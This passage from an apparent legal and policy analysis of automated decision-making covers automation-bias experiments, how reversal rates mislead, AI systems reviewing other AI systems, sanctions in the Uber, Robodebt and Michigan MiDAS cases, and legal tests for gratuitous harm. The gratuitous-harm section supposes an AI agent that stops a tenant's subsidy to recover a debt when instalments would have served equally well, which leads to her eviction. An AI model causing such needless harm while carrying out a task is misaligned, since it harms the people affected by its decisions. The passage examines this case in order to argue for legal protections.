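In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft's rule on human review is more prescriptive than the statute. Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override, but it also requires the reviewer to look at primary evidence and not default to the output. Those are the requirements that would stop a caseworker from approving a refusal in 96 seconds. The privacy group EPIC, by contrast, testified that many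 of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility.

### Whether reviewers catch a system's mistakes

Authority to disagree with an AI system does little good if people rarely disagree when they should. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between candidates for 16 occupations using CVs of similar quality. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured candidates of one race, participants favoured them too, up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought little of the advice.

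Professional experience may not prevent people from following discriminatory AI advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending choices with AI advice. It reported in 2025 that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

Training may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, and gave them six written cases to diagnose. Half could consult sound advice from ChatGPT on every case. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six answers. The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, although all were free to ignore the advice.

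In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In the first experiment, people with access to an AI assistant did 25 percentage points better than people without it when the assistant was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their performance but did not eliminate this pattern.

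Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 participants check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Requiring some of them to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than participants who liked it.

These experiments tested people making decisions with AI advice. Someone who reviews a refusal at the claimant's request has an advantage those participants lacked, because an objection such as "I have never worked at Northgate" directs attention to the likely mistake. The reviewer also has a disadvantage, because reversing the refusal means telling a colleague that the decision was wrong. Direct tests of appeal reviewers would be more informative than any of these studies.

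The findings still suggest some simple precautions. A reviewer could read the objection and the payslips before seeing the system's recommendation. Reversing a refusal should also take no more work than upholding it. If upholding takes one click and reversing takes a two-page memo, the Beck experiment suggests that reviewers will uphold too many refusals.

### Green's case against human-oversight rules

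In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm as a result. A promise of human oversight reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a flawed or controversial system without having to defend it. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the caseworker who approved the output.

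From 2014, Poland's job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could override the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Their authority therefore changed few outcomes, though this doesn't show that the program was often wrong.

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task and to give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the system went live.

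One reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which agencies can change. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs enough power over the outcome, enough understanding of the system and the situation, enough self-control and the right intentions. The caseworker with 300 recommendations a day has enough power but lacks understanding because she has no time to look at the file. Giving her 20 cases a day and the wage records might make her review much more effective.

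Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that correcting errors is only one purpose of involving a person. A person can also give reasons, treat someone with respect, take responsibility or slow down a process that moves too fast. They want lawmakers to specify which of these roles the person is meant to fill, then design the rules around it. A claimant may well value an hour with a courteous official who upholds the refusal, but she should not be told that this review made the decision more accurate unless someone has checked whether it did.

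Neither reply removes the need for the evidence Green demands, which an office could easily gather by slipping 50 invented files with known mistakes into its reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch. If they catch 12, the review misses about three-quarters of such mistakes, and the office should not rely on it to excuse a weak system. Review on request is easier to defend than routine approval of every output because it gives the affected person a say, but the office still has to decide whether it should use the system at all.

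### Why reversal rates mislead

If a reviewer reverses most of the refusals that reach them, the system may seem to be wrong most of the time. But suppose a system refuses 100 people, 10 appeal and 8 win. If the reviewer is always right, 8 refusals were wrong and 2 were correct. Nobody has examined the other 90. If all 90 were correct, the system made 8 mistakes, and if all 90 were wrong, it made 98:

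**successful appeals ≤ wrong refusals ≤ all refusals − failed appeals**

The 80% reversal rate doesn't show where in that range the true number lies. If the reviewer also makes mistakes, the range itself is too narrow.

Published figures from real systems leave ranges almost as wide. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run health plans for older and disabled Americans under the public Medicare programme, and patients often need the insurer's permission before treatment. The health research organisation KFF reported that insurers refused 3.2 million such requests in whole or in part in 2023. Anthropic publishes counts of the accounts it bans from its AI services and of the appeals, including for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

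| Decisions | Number | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2023 | 3.2 million | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% to 97.9% |
| Anthropic bans, July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.1% to 96.9% |
| Anthropic bans, July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.1% to 96.5% |

The percentages for Anthropic are calculated from its rounded counts, such as 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals in the second half of 2025. They are approximate because some appeals concern bans from an earlier period. The Medicare figures include refusals by staff as well as by software.

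An insurer that reverses 82% of appealed refusals does not necessarily make worse decisions than a company that reverses 3% of appealed bans, because appealed cases may not be typical. Patients may appeal mostly when a doctor tells them that they have a strong case, while many banned spammers may open another account instead of appealing. A low reversal rate could also mean that reviewers defer to the original decision, as many people in the experiments did. The number of appeals is also a poor guide, since people who don't appeal may agree with the outcome, may have given up or may not know that they can appeal.

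In platform moderation, the reversal rate varies with who reviews the decision. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that platforms had reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users had challenged internally since 2024. In the first half of 2025, outside dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The outside bodies may be more willing to disagree with a platform, or they may see stronger cases because only determined users get that far.

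In 2023, families sued the insurer UnitedHealth over a program that predicts how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the program was wrong 90% of the time, because more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. This inference is mistaken because the reversal rate covers only appealed refusals, and the families also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 refusals lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 succeed, so the number of wrong refusals could be anything from 18 to 9,998. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

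A random sample of all refusals gives a much better answer. The inspector general of the US health department examined 250 refusals that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and estimated that 13% of such refusals were wrong because the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That rate is far below the share of appeals that succeed, though the two figures come from different years and a patient who appeals can add documents. Even at 13%, 3.2 million refusals a year would include about 416,000 mistakes. Insurers reversed only about 306,000 of the 2023 refusals on appeal, and some of those may not have been mistakes given the documents the insurer had at the time.

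Medicare also avoids part of the problem because patients do not have to keep appealing. If an insurer upholds its refusal of treatment after a first appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer. A welfare office could do the same whenever it upholds a refusal that the claimant disputes on the facts.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

If human review often fails, a general right to have a human decide in the first place needs a better argument than accuracy. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for such a right and finds that none supports it across the board:

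- accuracy across the whole population
- people's interest in taking part and giving reasons
- the complaint that machines do not reason or treat people as individuals
- harmful effects on others

He limits the argument to decisions that organisations make in large numbers and with enough past data to make predictions, such as those about welfare, hiring and bail, so it doesn't cover most trials.

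In one of his examples, the city of Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city gave up the tool in 2018 and went back to human judgment, which found defective pipes far less often and left more people with bad water.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, predictions are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk have the predicted outcome. Huq thinks a right to well-made systems would usually address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination better than putting a person in charge.

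Such a right would help many people at once, because a court could order an office to repair a bad matching rule, but it would not uncover the individual mistakes a good rule makes. Suppose the welfare office's software makes 10,000 matches, assigns 97% confidence to each, and is right about 9,700. The software is perfectly calibrated, but it has attributed someone else's wages to 300 people, who each need someone to look at their own case.

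Huq opens with the case of Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, who was wrongly flagged by an automated background check and lost federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. He argues that because people design and train every system, claims to a human decision are about when people take part, not whether they do. His argument is therefore persuasive against requiring a human to decide every case first, but much weaker against letting a person reopen a disputed one.

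### Whether another AI system could conduct the review

An AI reviewer could examine every refusal within minutes, before anyone missed a payment. Caputo expects courts and legislatures to use AI to question large records at much lower cost, and a hearing officer could do the same. Current law mostly prevents AI from replacing the human reviewer. The GDPR requires human intervention, and the Digital Services Act forbids platforms to decide complaints by software alone. Colorado's August draft would even bar the human reviewer from using automated decision-making technology to help with the review. That would prevent a second program from making the decision for the reviewer, but it could also deprive her of a tool that would flag mismatched addresses.

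An AI reviewer's ability to find mistakes depends largely on whether it makes different mistakes from the system it reviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them. Goel et al. (2025) found that language models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

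Suppose the office has wrongly refused 300 people. A second system that misses 10% of those mistakes leaves 30 people without help, while one that shares the first system's weaknesses and misses 60% leaves 180. Buying the second system from another company may not remove the shared weaknesses. If both systems receive only names and birth years, both will match the claimant to the warehouse worker. A human reviewer who sees only what was on the caseworker's screen has the same limitation. A phone call to Northgate would help more than a better model because it adds evidence that the first system never had.

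The reviewer also needs to be independent of whoever benefits from the refusal. If the software company supplies both the system that decides and the system that reviews, it has a commercial reason not to sell a reviewer that exposes mistakes in its main product. An outside body could choose the reviewing system, test it on files with known mistakes and hide the first system's answer from it.

Finally, a reviewer that can only advise may change nothing, whether it is a person, a program or a dispute body whose rulings a platform may ignore. An office might hesitate to let software change decisions, but it could let the second system restore a payment by itself, while only a person could uphold a refusal. If the system restored a payment wrongly, the office would lose some money that it might recover later. If it failed to restore a family's payment, a person would still look at the file.

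## Penalties and compensation when the duties are breached

If a welfare office stops a claimant's payment without notice or reasons and then ignores her appeal, a regulator may fine the office, a court may cancel the decision, or she may recover her money with compensation. Repaying her helps with the rent, which a fine doesn't do, but may not persuade the office to change its software.

### The fine against Uber

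The largest penalty so far for automated decisions began with a complaint from France. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), investigated.

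The case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, the AP found, permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn through the app while their accounts were closed.

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. The AP found two breaches of the GDPR, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had made significant decisions by software alone and had not told drivers enough about them. The French authority refers to a "complete absence of human intervention", so the AP did not have to decide whether a reviewer had done enough.

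Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's defence that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removal. Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one of the two grounds, and the AP has not published a total. Uber could also lose the case even if it proves that it never automated permanent removal, because a temporary suspension can be a significant decision too.

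Uber has appealed the €825 million fine it received from the Dutch regulator over automated driver blocking. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber is also contesting two earlier Dutch fines that grew out of the same complaint. Regulators had announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by May 2026, and close to 40% of that total had been annulled by courts or was being challenged by companies.

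Even if the fine is upheld in full, the money will go to the Dutch state, so drivers who want compensation must sue. A Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a case for them. A separate Dutch collective action, summarised in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, seeks damages over how Uber's software sets pay and allocates rides, not over closed accounts.

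### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It averaged the income in people's tax records over fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported when claiming benefits. Suppose someone correctly reported no income while out of work for half the year, then earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the other half. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while unemployed.

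People then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips and bank statements from years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have demanded those documents itself. The department gave people few ways to find out why it thought they owed money, and many also lacked truthful notice. Sheehy and Ng write in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law* that recipients did not know software was involved and assumed a person had checked the sums.

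The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Nobody has a reliable error rate. Every debt that rested only on income averaging was legally invalid, because the government admitted it had no legal basis for such debts. But when officials recalculated debts from better evidence, they found that some people had been overpaid by at least as much as the government had taken from them.

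People could seek review of their debts, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. But each ruling cancelled only one person's debt, and the government kept using averaging for everyone else, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) recounts. The government abandoned averaging only in November 2019, when it faced a class action and conceded a test case by Deanna Amato.

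The Australian government promised to refund the money it had collected unlawfully under its Robodebt scheme, and in 2020 it agreed to pay a further A$112 million. The judge who approved that settlement in 2021 saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. A royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and the claimants used them to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. The government still admits no liability, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

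People who repaid money can take A$1,750 without proving further loss. Those who claim individually can get more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. The court expects the last payments by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

### Michigan's fraud-detection system

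In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system from private vendors, to look for fraud in benefit claims. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the system had wrongly accused about 40,000 people by 2015. The state took wages and tax refunds, and some people lost their homes or went bankrupt.

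The most often cited error rate, 93%, comes from an initial state review, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The agency's fuller review in August 2017 found errors in 85% of the 40,195 cases that the software had decided alone, and in 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some part. Staff therefore let many mistakes through, but the comparison does not show how many they prevented, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

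In 2016 Michigan's state auditor found that the unemployment agency had not properly notified people it accused of fraud in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The accusations also lacked reasons. When people challenged them, Carr writes, neither the agency nor the state could produce supporting evidence.

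The state refunded money it had taken, but people who had lost a home or a car wanted damages as well. They sued in 2015. The state argued that they could not claim money for a breach of their constitutional rights, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could. The state then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people share the money, or roughly $6,700 each before legal fees.

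They are fewer than one in twelve of those wrongly accused. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, only people whose money the state seized on or after 9 March 2015 qualified. That date is six months before the lawsuit, and Michigan gave people six months to bring such a claim against the state.

### Houston's teacher scores

A court can also object to the use of an unexplained system before anyone proves its results are wrong. Houston's school district rated teachers with software from SAS that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS kept its method secret, and the district could not check the scores itself.

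In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' due-process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He rejected their other constitutional claims. He did not order SAS, the company that calculated the scores, to reveal its method. If a public employer bases dismissals on secret algorithms, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The case never reached trial. Later that year the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 in legal costs.

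### What each sanction does

| Sanction | What the person harmed gets | What the deployer faces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fine | Nothing directly | A penalty linked to turnover, often after years of appeals | Uber |
| Annulment | A cancelled decision, sometimes only a fresh one | Redoing one case, or losing the whole system if the ruling covers it | Robodebt tribunal rulings |
| Repayment | The money the deployer took or withheld | Giving up money it had no right to | Robodebt refunds |
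| Damages | Money for further losses, usually with proof | Paying more than it gained | Michigan |
| Attorney general's action | Usually nothing directly | A penalty for each violation, often after a chance to put things right | Colorado |

Under French law, a decision that a public body has made solely by algorithm since July 2020 is void unless it mentions the algorithm. Annulment is a strong remedy for someone whose payments were stopped, because the payments should resume. It does less for someone whose first application was refused, who still has no benefit until the office decides again.

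Damages can cover losses that a refund does not, such as overdraft charges, but the person must usually prove the loss. Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for both financial loss and distress. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the harm need not be serious, but that a breach alone is not enough. A claimant who received no explanation would have to show what harm this caused her.

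### Enforcement in Colorado

Under Colorado's new law, only the attorney general can enforce the duties of notice, explanation and review. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, with a penalty of up to $20,000. The attorney general must generally give the company 60 days to fix the violation before suing. People who never received a notice cannot sue under this law, though they can still use other laws, such as those against discrimination.

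Suppose an employer rejects 1,000 applicants without sending the required notices. In theory it risks having to pay $20 million, but it may pay nothing if it sends the notices within 60 days of a letter from the attorney general. By then it has filled the jobs, so a successful review may come too late to help any of the applicants.

A chance to cure a violation makes sense for a small firm that misread a new law, and a late notice is better for the applicants than none. But it also lets a company wait to comply until somebody catches it. A rule that excused only the first violation, and only if the company offered a remedy to everyone affected, would remove much of the incentive to wait.

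American credit law gives people more power. An applicant who does not get the required reasons for a refusal can sue the lender for actual losses, legal costs and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Recovering legal costs matters most, since few lawyers would otherwise take a case over one missing letter. Some companies will settle weak claims to save money, but Colorado's approach depends on a single office noticing the breach. New York City's experience with its hiring law shows how little an agency may find when it waits for complaints.

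### Which sanctions change conduct

A company that thinks only about money will comply if:

**chance of a penalty × penalty that survives appeal > saving from the breach**

More inspections can deter breaches as effectively as larger fines. Suppose an employer saves €3 million a year by skipping reviews and has a 2% yearly chance of paying €100 million. The expected penalty is €2 million a year, so the breach is profitable. If more inspections raise the chance to 5%, the expected penalty rises to €5 million and compliance is cheaper.

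The formula works poorly for public bodies because taxpayers pay. Robodebt cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. That total appears to include the A$1.763 billion in debts the government should never have claimed. None of the settlement money comes from the officials and ministers responsible.

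| Case | Harm began | Practice ended | Money for the people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 2018 | Before the fine | None from the fine |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2019 | Refunds from 2020, first settlement payments in 2022, last ones due by July 2028 |
| Michigan | October 2013 | August 2015 | Refunds first, then settlement payments in 2024 |

In each case the practice ended before the fine or the damages. Uber had stopped by the time the AP announced its decision, although the investigation may have influenced Uber to stop. Michigan changed its system after public criticism. In Australia and Houston, the pressure came from lawsuits that threatened the whole method. Because these are famous failures, they can't show how many other organisations have complied for fear of a large fine. But they suggest that a court or regulator needs the power to suspend a harmful system in order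 to stop it quickly, and that the system may keep running if people can only challenge it through individual appeals.

The people harmed did best when they did not have to file a claim. The Australian government had records of whom it had charged, and by the time of the first settlement it had already refunded A$707.9 million of the A$751 million it had collected. People had to register for the second settlement, and only about 125,000 did. A deployer that finds a faulty rule should use its records to repay everyone affected, including people who never appealed. Compensation for a lost home will take longer, because somebody has to examine each case.

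### Dividing liability between provider and deployer

A deployer that breaches a duty has often bought the system from a supplier. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data normally owes the duties to the affected person. If the supplier shares responsibility for the harm, the person can claim the full amount from either of them, and whichever one pays can recover the other's share. A supplier whose score largely determines the outcome may also owe the duties itself, as SCHUFA did.

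The EU AI Act sets separate duties for providers and deployers, and most breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the article that sets those fines does not list Article 86, the right to an explanation, so each member state has to choose the penalty for violating it. The Act gives people no right to damages.

New EU rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, make software producers liable without proof of fault. They cover injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. They don't cover a missed benefit payment by itself, so a claimant who only lost $900 could not use them. A claimant who developed a psychiatric illness because a benefit was refused might be able to use them against the provider.

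A deployer may be unable to explain a system because the supplier treats the method as a trade secret, as SAS did, or sends only a score. The supplier may also have replaced the version that made the decision, or the model may be too complex for anyone to trace how it reached a result. Sheehy and Ng call this last problem the "technical black box". They distinguish it from a "legal black box", in which an office cannot explain a decision and so cannot give people the reasons they need to seek review.

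Neither complexity nor secrecy excuses the deployer in the cases described here. This applies even to a small office that depends on a large supplier, though it may seem harsh, because the office, unlike the claimant, chose the system and could have refused to buy one it couldn't explain.

The office's contract with the supplier then determines who bears the cost. Suppose a faulty matching rule costs 2,000 households $900 each, or $1.8 million in total, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at its yearly fee of $200,000. The office can recover only $100 of each $900, so the supplier has little financial reason to fix the rule. Michigan's $20 million settlement was also with the state, although private companies had built MiDAS. An office with enough bargaining power should insist that the supplier pay for errors it causes and help explain disputed results. The office should also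 pay the households first and argue with the supplier afterwards.

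## How the duties relate to bans on gratuitous harm

A deployer can fully comply with the duties to provide notice, reasons and review and still harm people for no good reason. Suppose a tenant owes a city housing office €1,200 in overpaid rent subsidy, and the office tells an AI agent to recover the money within a year. The agent stops her subsidy of €400 a month for three months, which recovers the full amount. She can't pay her rent, and her landlord evicts her. If the agent had deducted €100 a month for twelve months, the office would also have recovered the full amount and she would have kept her home.

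### Justified, mistaken and gratuitous harm

A lender that refuses a loan harms the applicant, who may lose the house she wanted to buy. The harm is *justified* if she would probably have been unable to repay, because a sound lending business has to refuse some people. It is *mistaken* if the lender refused her because its file listed someone else's debts, in which case correcting the file would reverse the decision. The tenant's eviction is *gratuitous*. Everything in her file is already true, so better data would not save her home.

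Mistaken harm is also needless in a sense, since a lender gains nothing by turning away a good customer. One way to tell it apart from gratuitous harm is to assume that the file is accurate. The loan refusal then makes sense, but the eviction still doesn't.

Three tests cover most of what the law bans under this heading:

- **Purpose:** does the harm serve a purpose within the delegated authority?
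- **Milder means:** would a less harmful action have served that purpose equally well?
- **Proportion:** is the harm out of proportion to the gain?

Harm is gratuitous if it fails either the purpose test or the test of milder means. Disproportionate harm is a separate wrong, because the purpose required the harm but was not important enough to justify it.

Stopping the tenant's subsidy passes the purpose test, because the office is allowed to recover overpayments. It fails the test of milder means, and notice, reasons and review do not change that. Suppose the office tells her in advance that an AI agent chose this method, gives the true reason and offers a review. A careful reviewer confirms that she owes €1,200 and that the rules let the office withhold subsidy. She still loses her home, for no gain to anyone. The reviewer could have prevented this only if the rules allowed them to compare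 ways of recovering the money as well as check the debt.

Twelve instalments would serve the office's purpose equally well, because they meet the one-year deadline in its own instruction. The office would wait on average four and a half months longer for each euro, which at 3% interest costs it €13.50. That is too little to matter under the test. If every trivial saving counted, a deployer could nearly always find one, and the test would ban almost nothing.

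Now suppose the tenant's entitlement to subsidy ends after eleven months. She can't spare more than €100 a month without falling behind on her rent, and the office has no realistic way to collect anything after the subsidy ends. Instalments would then recover only €1,100. Stopping the subsidy recovers €100 more, so it is no longer gratuitous, and the decision depends on whether the extra €100 justifies an eviction.

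The office may prefer to set the eviction against the whole €1,200. But €1,100 comes in either way, so the fair comparison is between what the harsher method adds on each side:

**added harm to the tenant against added money for the office**

If the city then has to put her in a hotel at €90 a night, the extra €100 will pay for just over one night, so this eviction is plainly disproportionate. But if instalments could recover only €200, stopping the subsidy would bring in an extra €1,000, and sensible officials might disagree about what to do.

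### Existing bans on needless harm

Several bodies of law already use one or more of these tests, though none applies to everything an AI system might do.

| Rule | Purpose | Milder means | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Civil Code, section 226 | Yes, but any other possible purpose defeats the claim | No | No |
| Proportionality test in rights law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US ban on cruel and unusual punishment | Yes | Partly | Yes, for gross disproportion |
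| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(c) | Partly: "unjustified" treatment | Not expressly | Yes: "disproportionate" treatment |
| EU AI Act, the two bans added in 2026 | No, apart from narrow exceptions | No | No |

Section 226 of the German Civil Code forbids someone to exercise a right if its "only possible purpose consists in causing damage to another" (LawEuro's translation, *German Civil Code (BGB)*). In 1909 Germany's highest civil court applied it to a father who had barred his son from visiting the mother's grave on his estate. The test is whether exercising the right could have any other purpose, so the injured person does not have to prove spite. That would be useful against a deployer whose software has no motives that a court could examine.

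The wording also makes the ban very narrow. Recovering €1,200 is a possible purpose, so section 226 would not help the tenant even if her landlord were a private company collecting the debt itself. Max-EuP 2012's *Abuse of Law* traces the section to a Roman concept of using one's rights to spite a neighbour, and says the section has had very little practical effect.

The Swiss Civil Code of 1912 is broader. It requires good faith and denies protection to an obvious abuse of a right. Swiss courts have found abuse when someone could have exercised a right more gently at no disadvantage to themselves but did not, which is close to the test of milder means. German law also has a stricter rule for a different situation. Under section 228, a person who destroys someone else's property to avert a danger that property poses acts lawfully only if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to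 the danger.

Many courts apply a four-step proportionality test when a state limits a constitutional or human right. *Justifying the culture of justification* lists the steps. First, the state's goal must be legitimate. Second, the measure must contribute to that goal. Third, no less restrictive alternative may be equally effective. Fourth, the court weighs the importance of the goal against the seriousness of the interference. The €1,200 version of the tenant's case fails at the third step, while the €1,100 version reaches the fourth.

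A person can use this test only if the state has limited one of her rights. In Germany this is easy to show, because the Constitutional Court held in 1957 that the constitution protects a general freedom to do as one pleases, so almost any burden counts. In other countries the tenant might have to rely on a right to respect for her home. English courts still judge many official decisions by a more lenient standard of reasonableness. In most countries, a private lender has no duty to treat its customers proportionately.

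**Inflicting pain as punishment.** The US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments. In *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), the Supreme Court read this as excluding the "unnecessary and wanton infliction of pain" and punishments grossly out of proportion to the crime. *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002) concerned Larry Hope, an Alabama prisoner whom guards had handcuffed to a hitching post for about seven hours, shirtless in the sun, with little water and no toilet breaks. Hope had fought with a guard earlier that day, but he was already in handcuffs and leg irons when the guards took him to the post. The treatment therefore no longer kept anyone safe, and the Court called it gratuitous. Courts give guards more latitude when they are trying to stop a riot. The ban protects prisoners, so neither the tenant nor a welfare claimant could use it.

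Article 5(1)(c) of the EU AI Act bans some forms of social scoring, in which an AI system rates people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that is either in an unrelated social context or "unjustified or disproportionate" to the behaviour or its gravity (text reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

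The agent in the example only followed up a debt and scored nobody's behaviour, so the ban in Article 5 does not apply. If the housing office had rated its tenants for two years on late payments and neighbours' complaints, then stopped the subsidies of those with low ratings, an eviction over €1,200 could well breach Article 5, although the harm to the tenant would be the same.

### The outright bans of 2026

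In 2026 the EU added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and one on systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. A company that sells an app that digitally undresses real people in photographs without their consent cannot argue that its customers have artistic purposes, or that the people shown suffer little because few others see the results.

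The legislators weighed the competing interests when they wrote the bans. In the preamble to its amendment, the European Union calls the bans proportionate limits on free expression and business, partly because they are "closely tailored". The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish depictions or brightening an existing photograph without exposing more of the body. Doctors may use such systems in an emergency when a patient cannot consent. Police investigating abuse and experts testing whether a system complies can also have a defence where national law provides one.

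Deciding whether a provider has breached the ban still takes some judgment. A provider that never intended its image generator to produce such images breaches the ban only if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A deployer breaches it only by using the system for the prohibited purpose, so generating such an image by accident is not a breach. The Act does not treat someone who uses an AI system purely privately as a deployer, so this ban does not cover a man who makes a fake nude from a photograph of his neighbour for himself, though he may be breaking other laws, including criminal law.

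This kind of ban is easier to build into software than a proportionality test, because a developer can train a model to refuse a described type of image. It suits harms that are almost never justified. Legislators could not ban every eviction or every refusal of a loan or benefit, because these decisions are sometimes justified. For ordinary delegated decisions, someone has to examine the purpose and the alternatives in each case.

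### Developers' rules on side effects and cruelty

An instruction such as "recover the money" leaves the method to the agent, so developers have written rules about how it should choose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It recommends "controlling side effects" to reduce the damage from such errors, and taking extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI similarly expects agents to fill in missing details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

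An agent that followed these rules would probably choose instalments, or ask an official before stopping the subsidy. But the rules work best against harm that the principal never wanted. If the office expressly orders the subsidy stopped, OpenAI's models are meant to obey unless a higher-ranking rule forbids it, and the higher-ranking rules mostly address graver matters than one tenant's eviction. A legal ban on gratuitous harm would also protect the tenant from the office's deliberate choices. Nor can she enforce a developer's document, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect this one.

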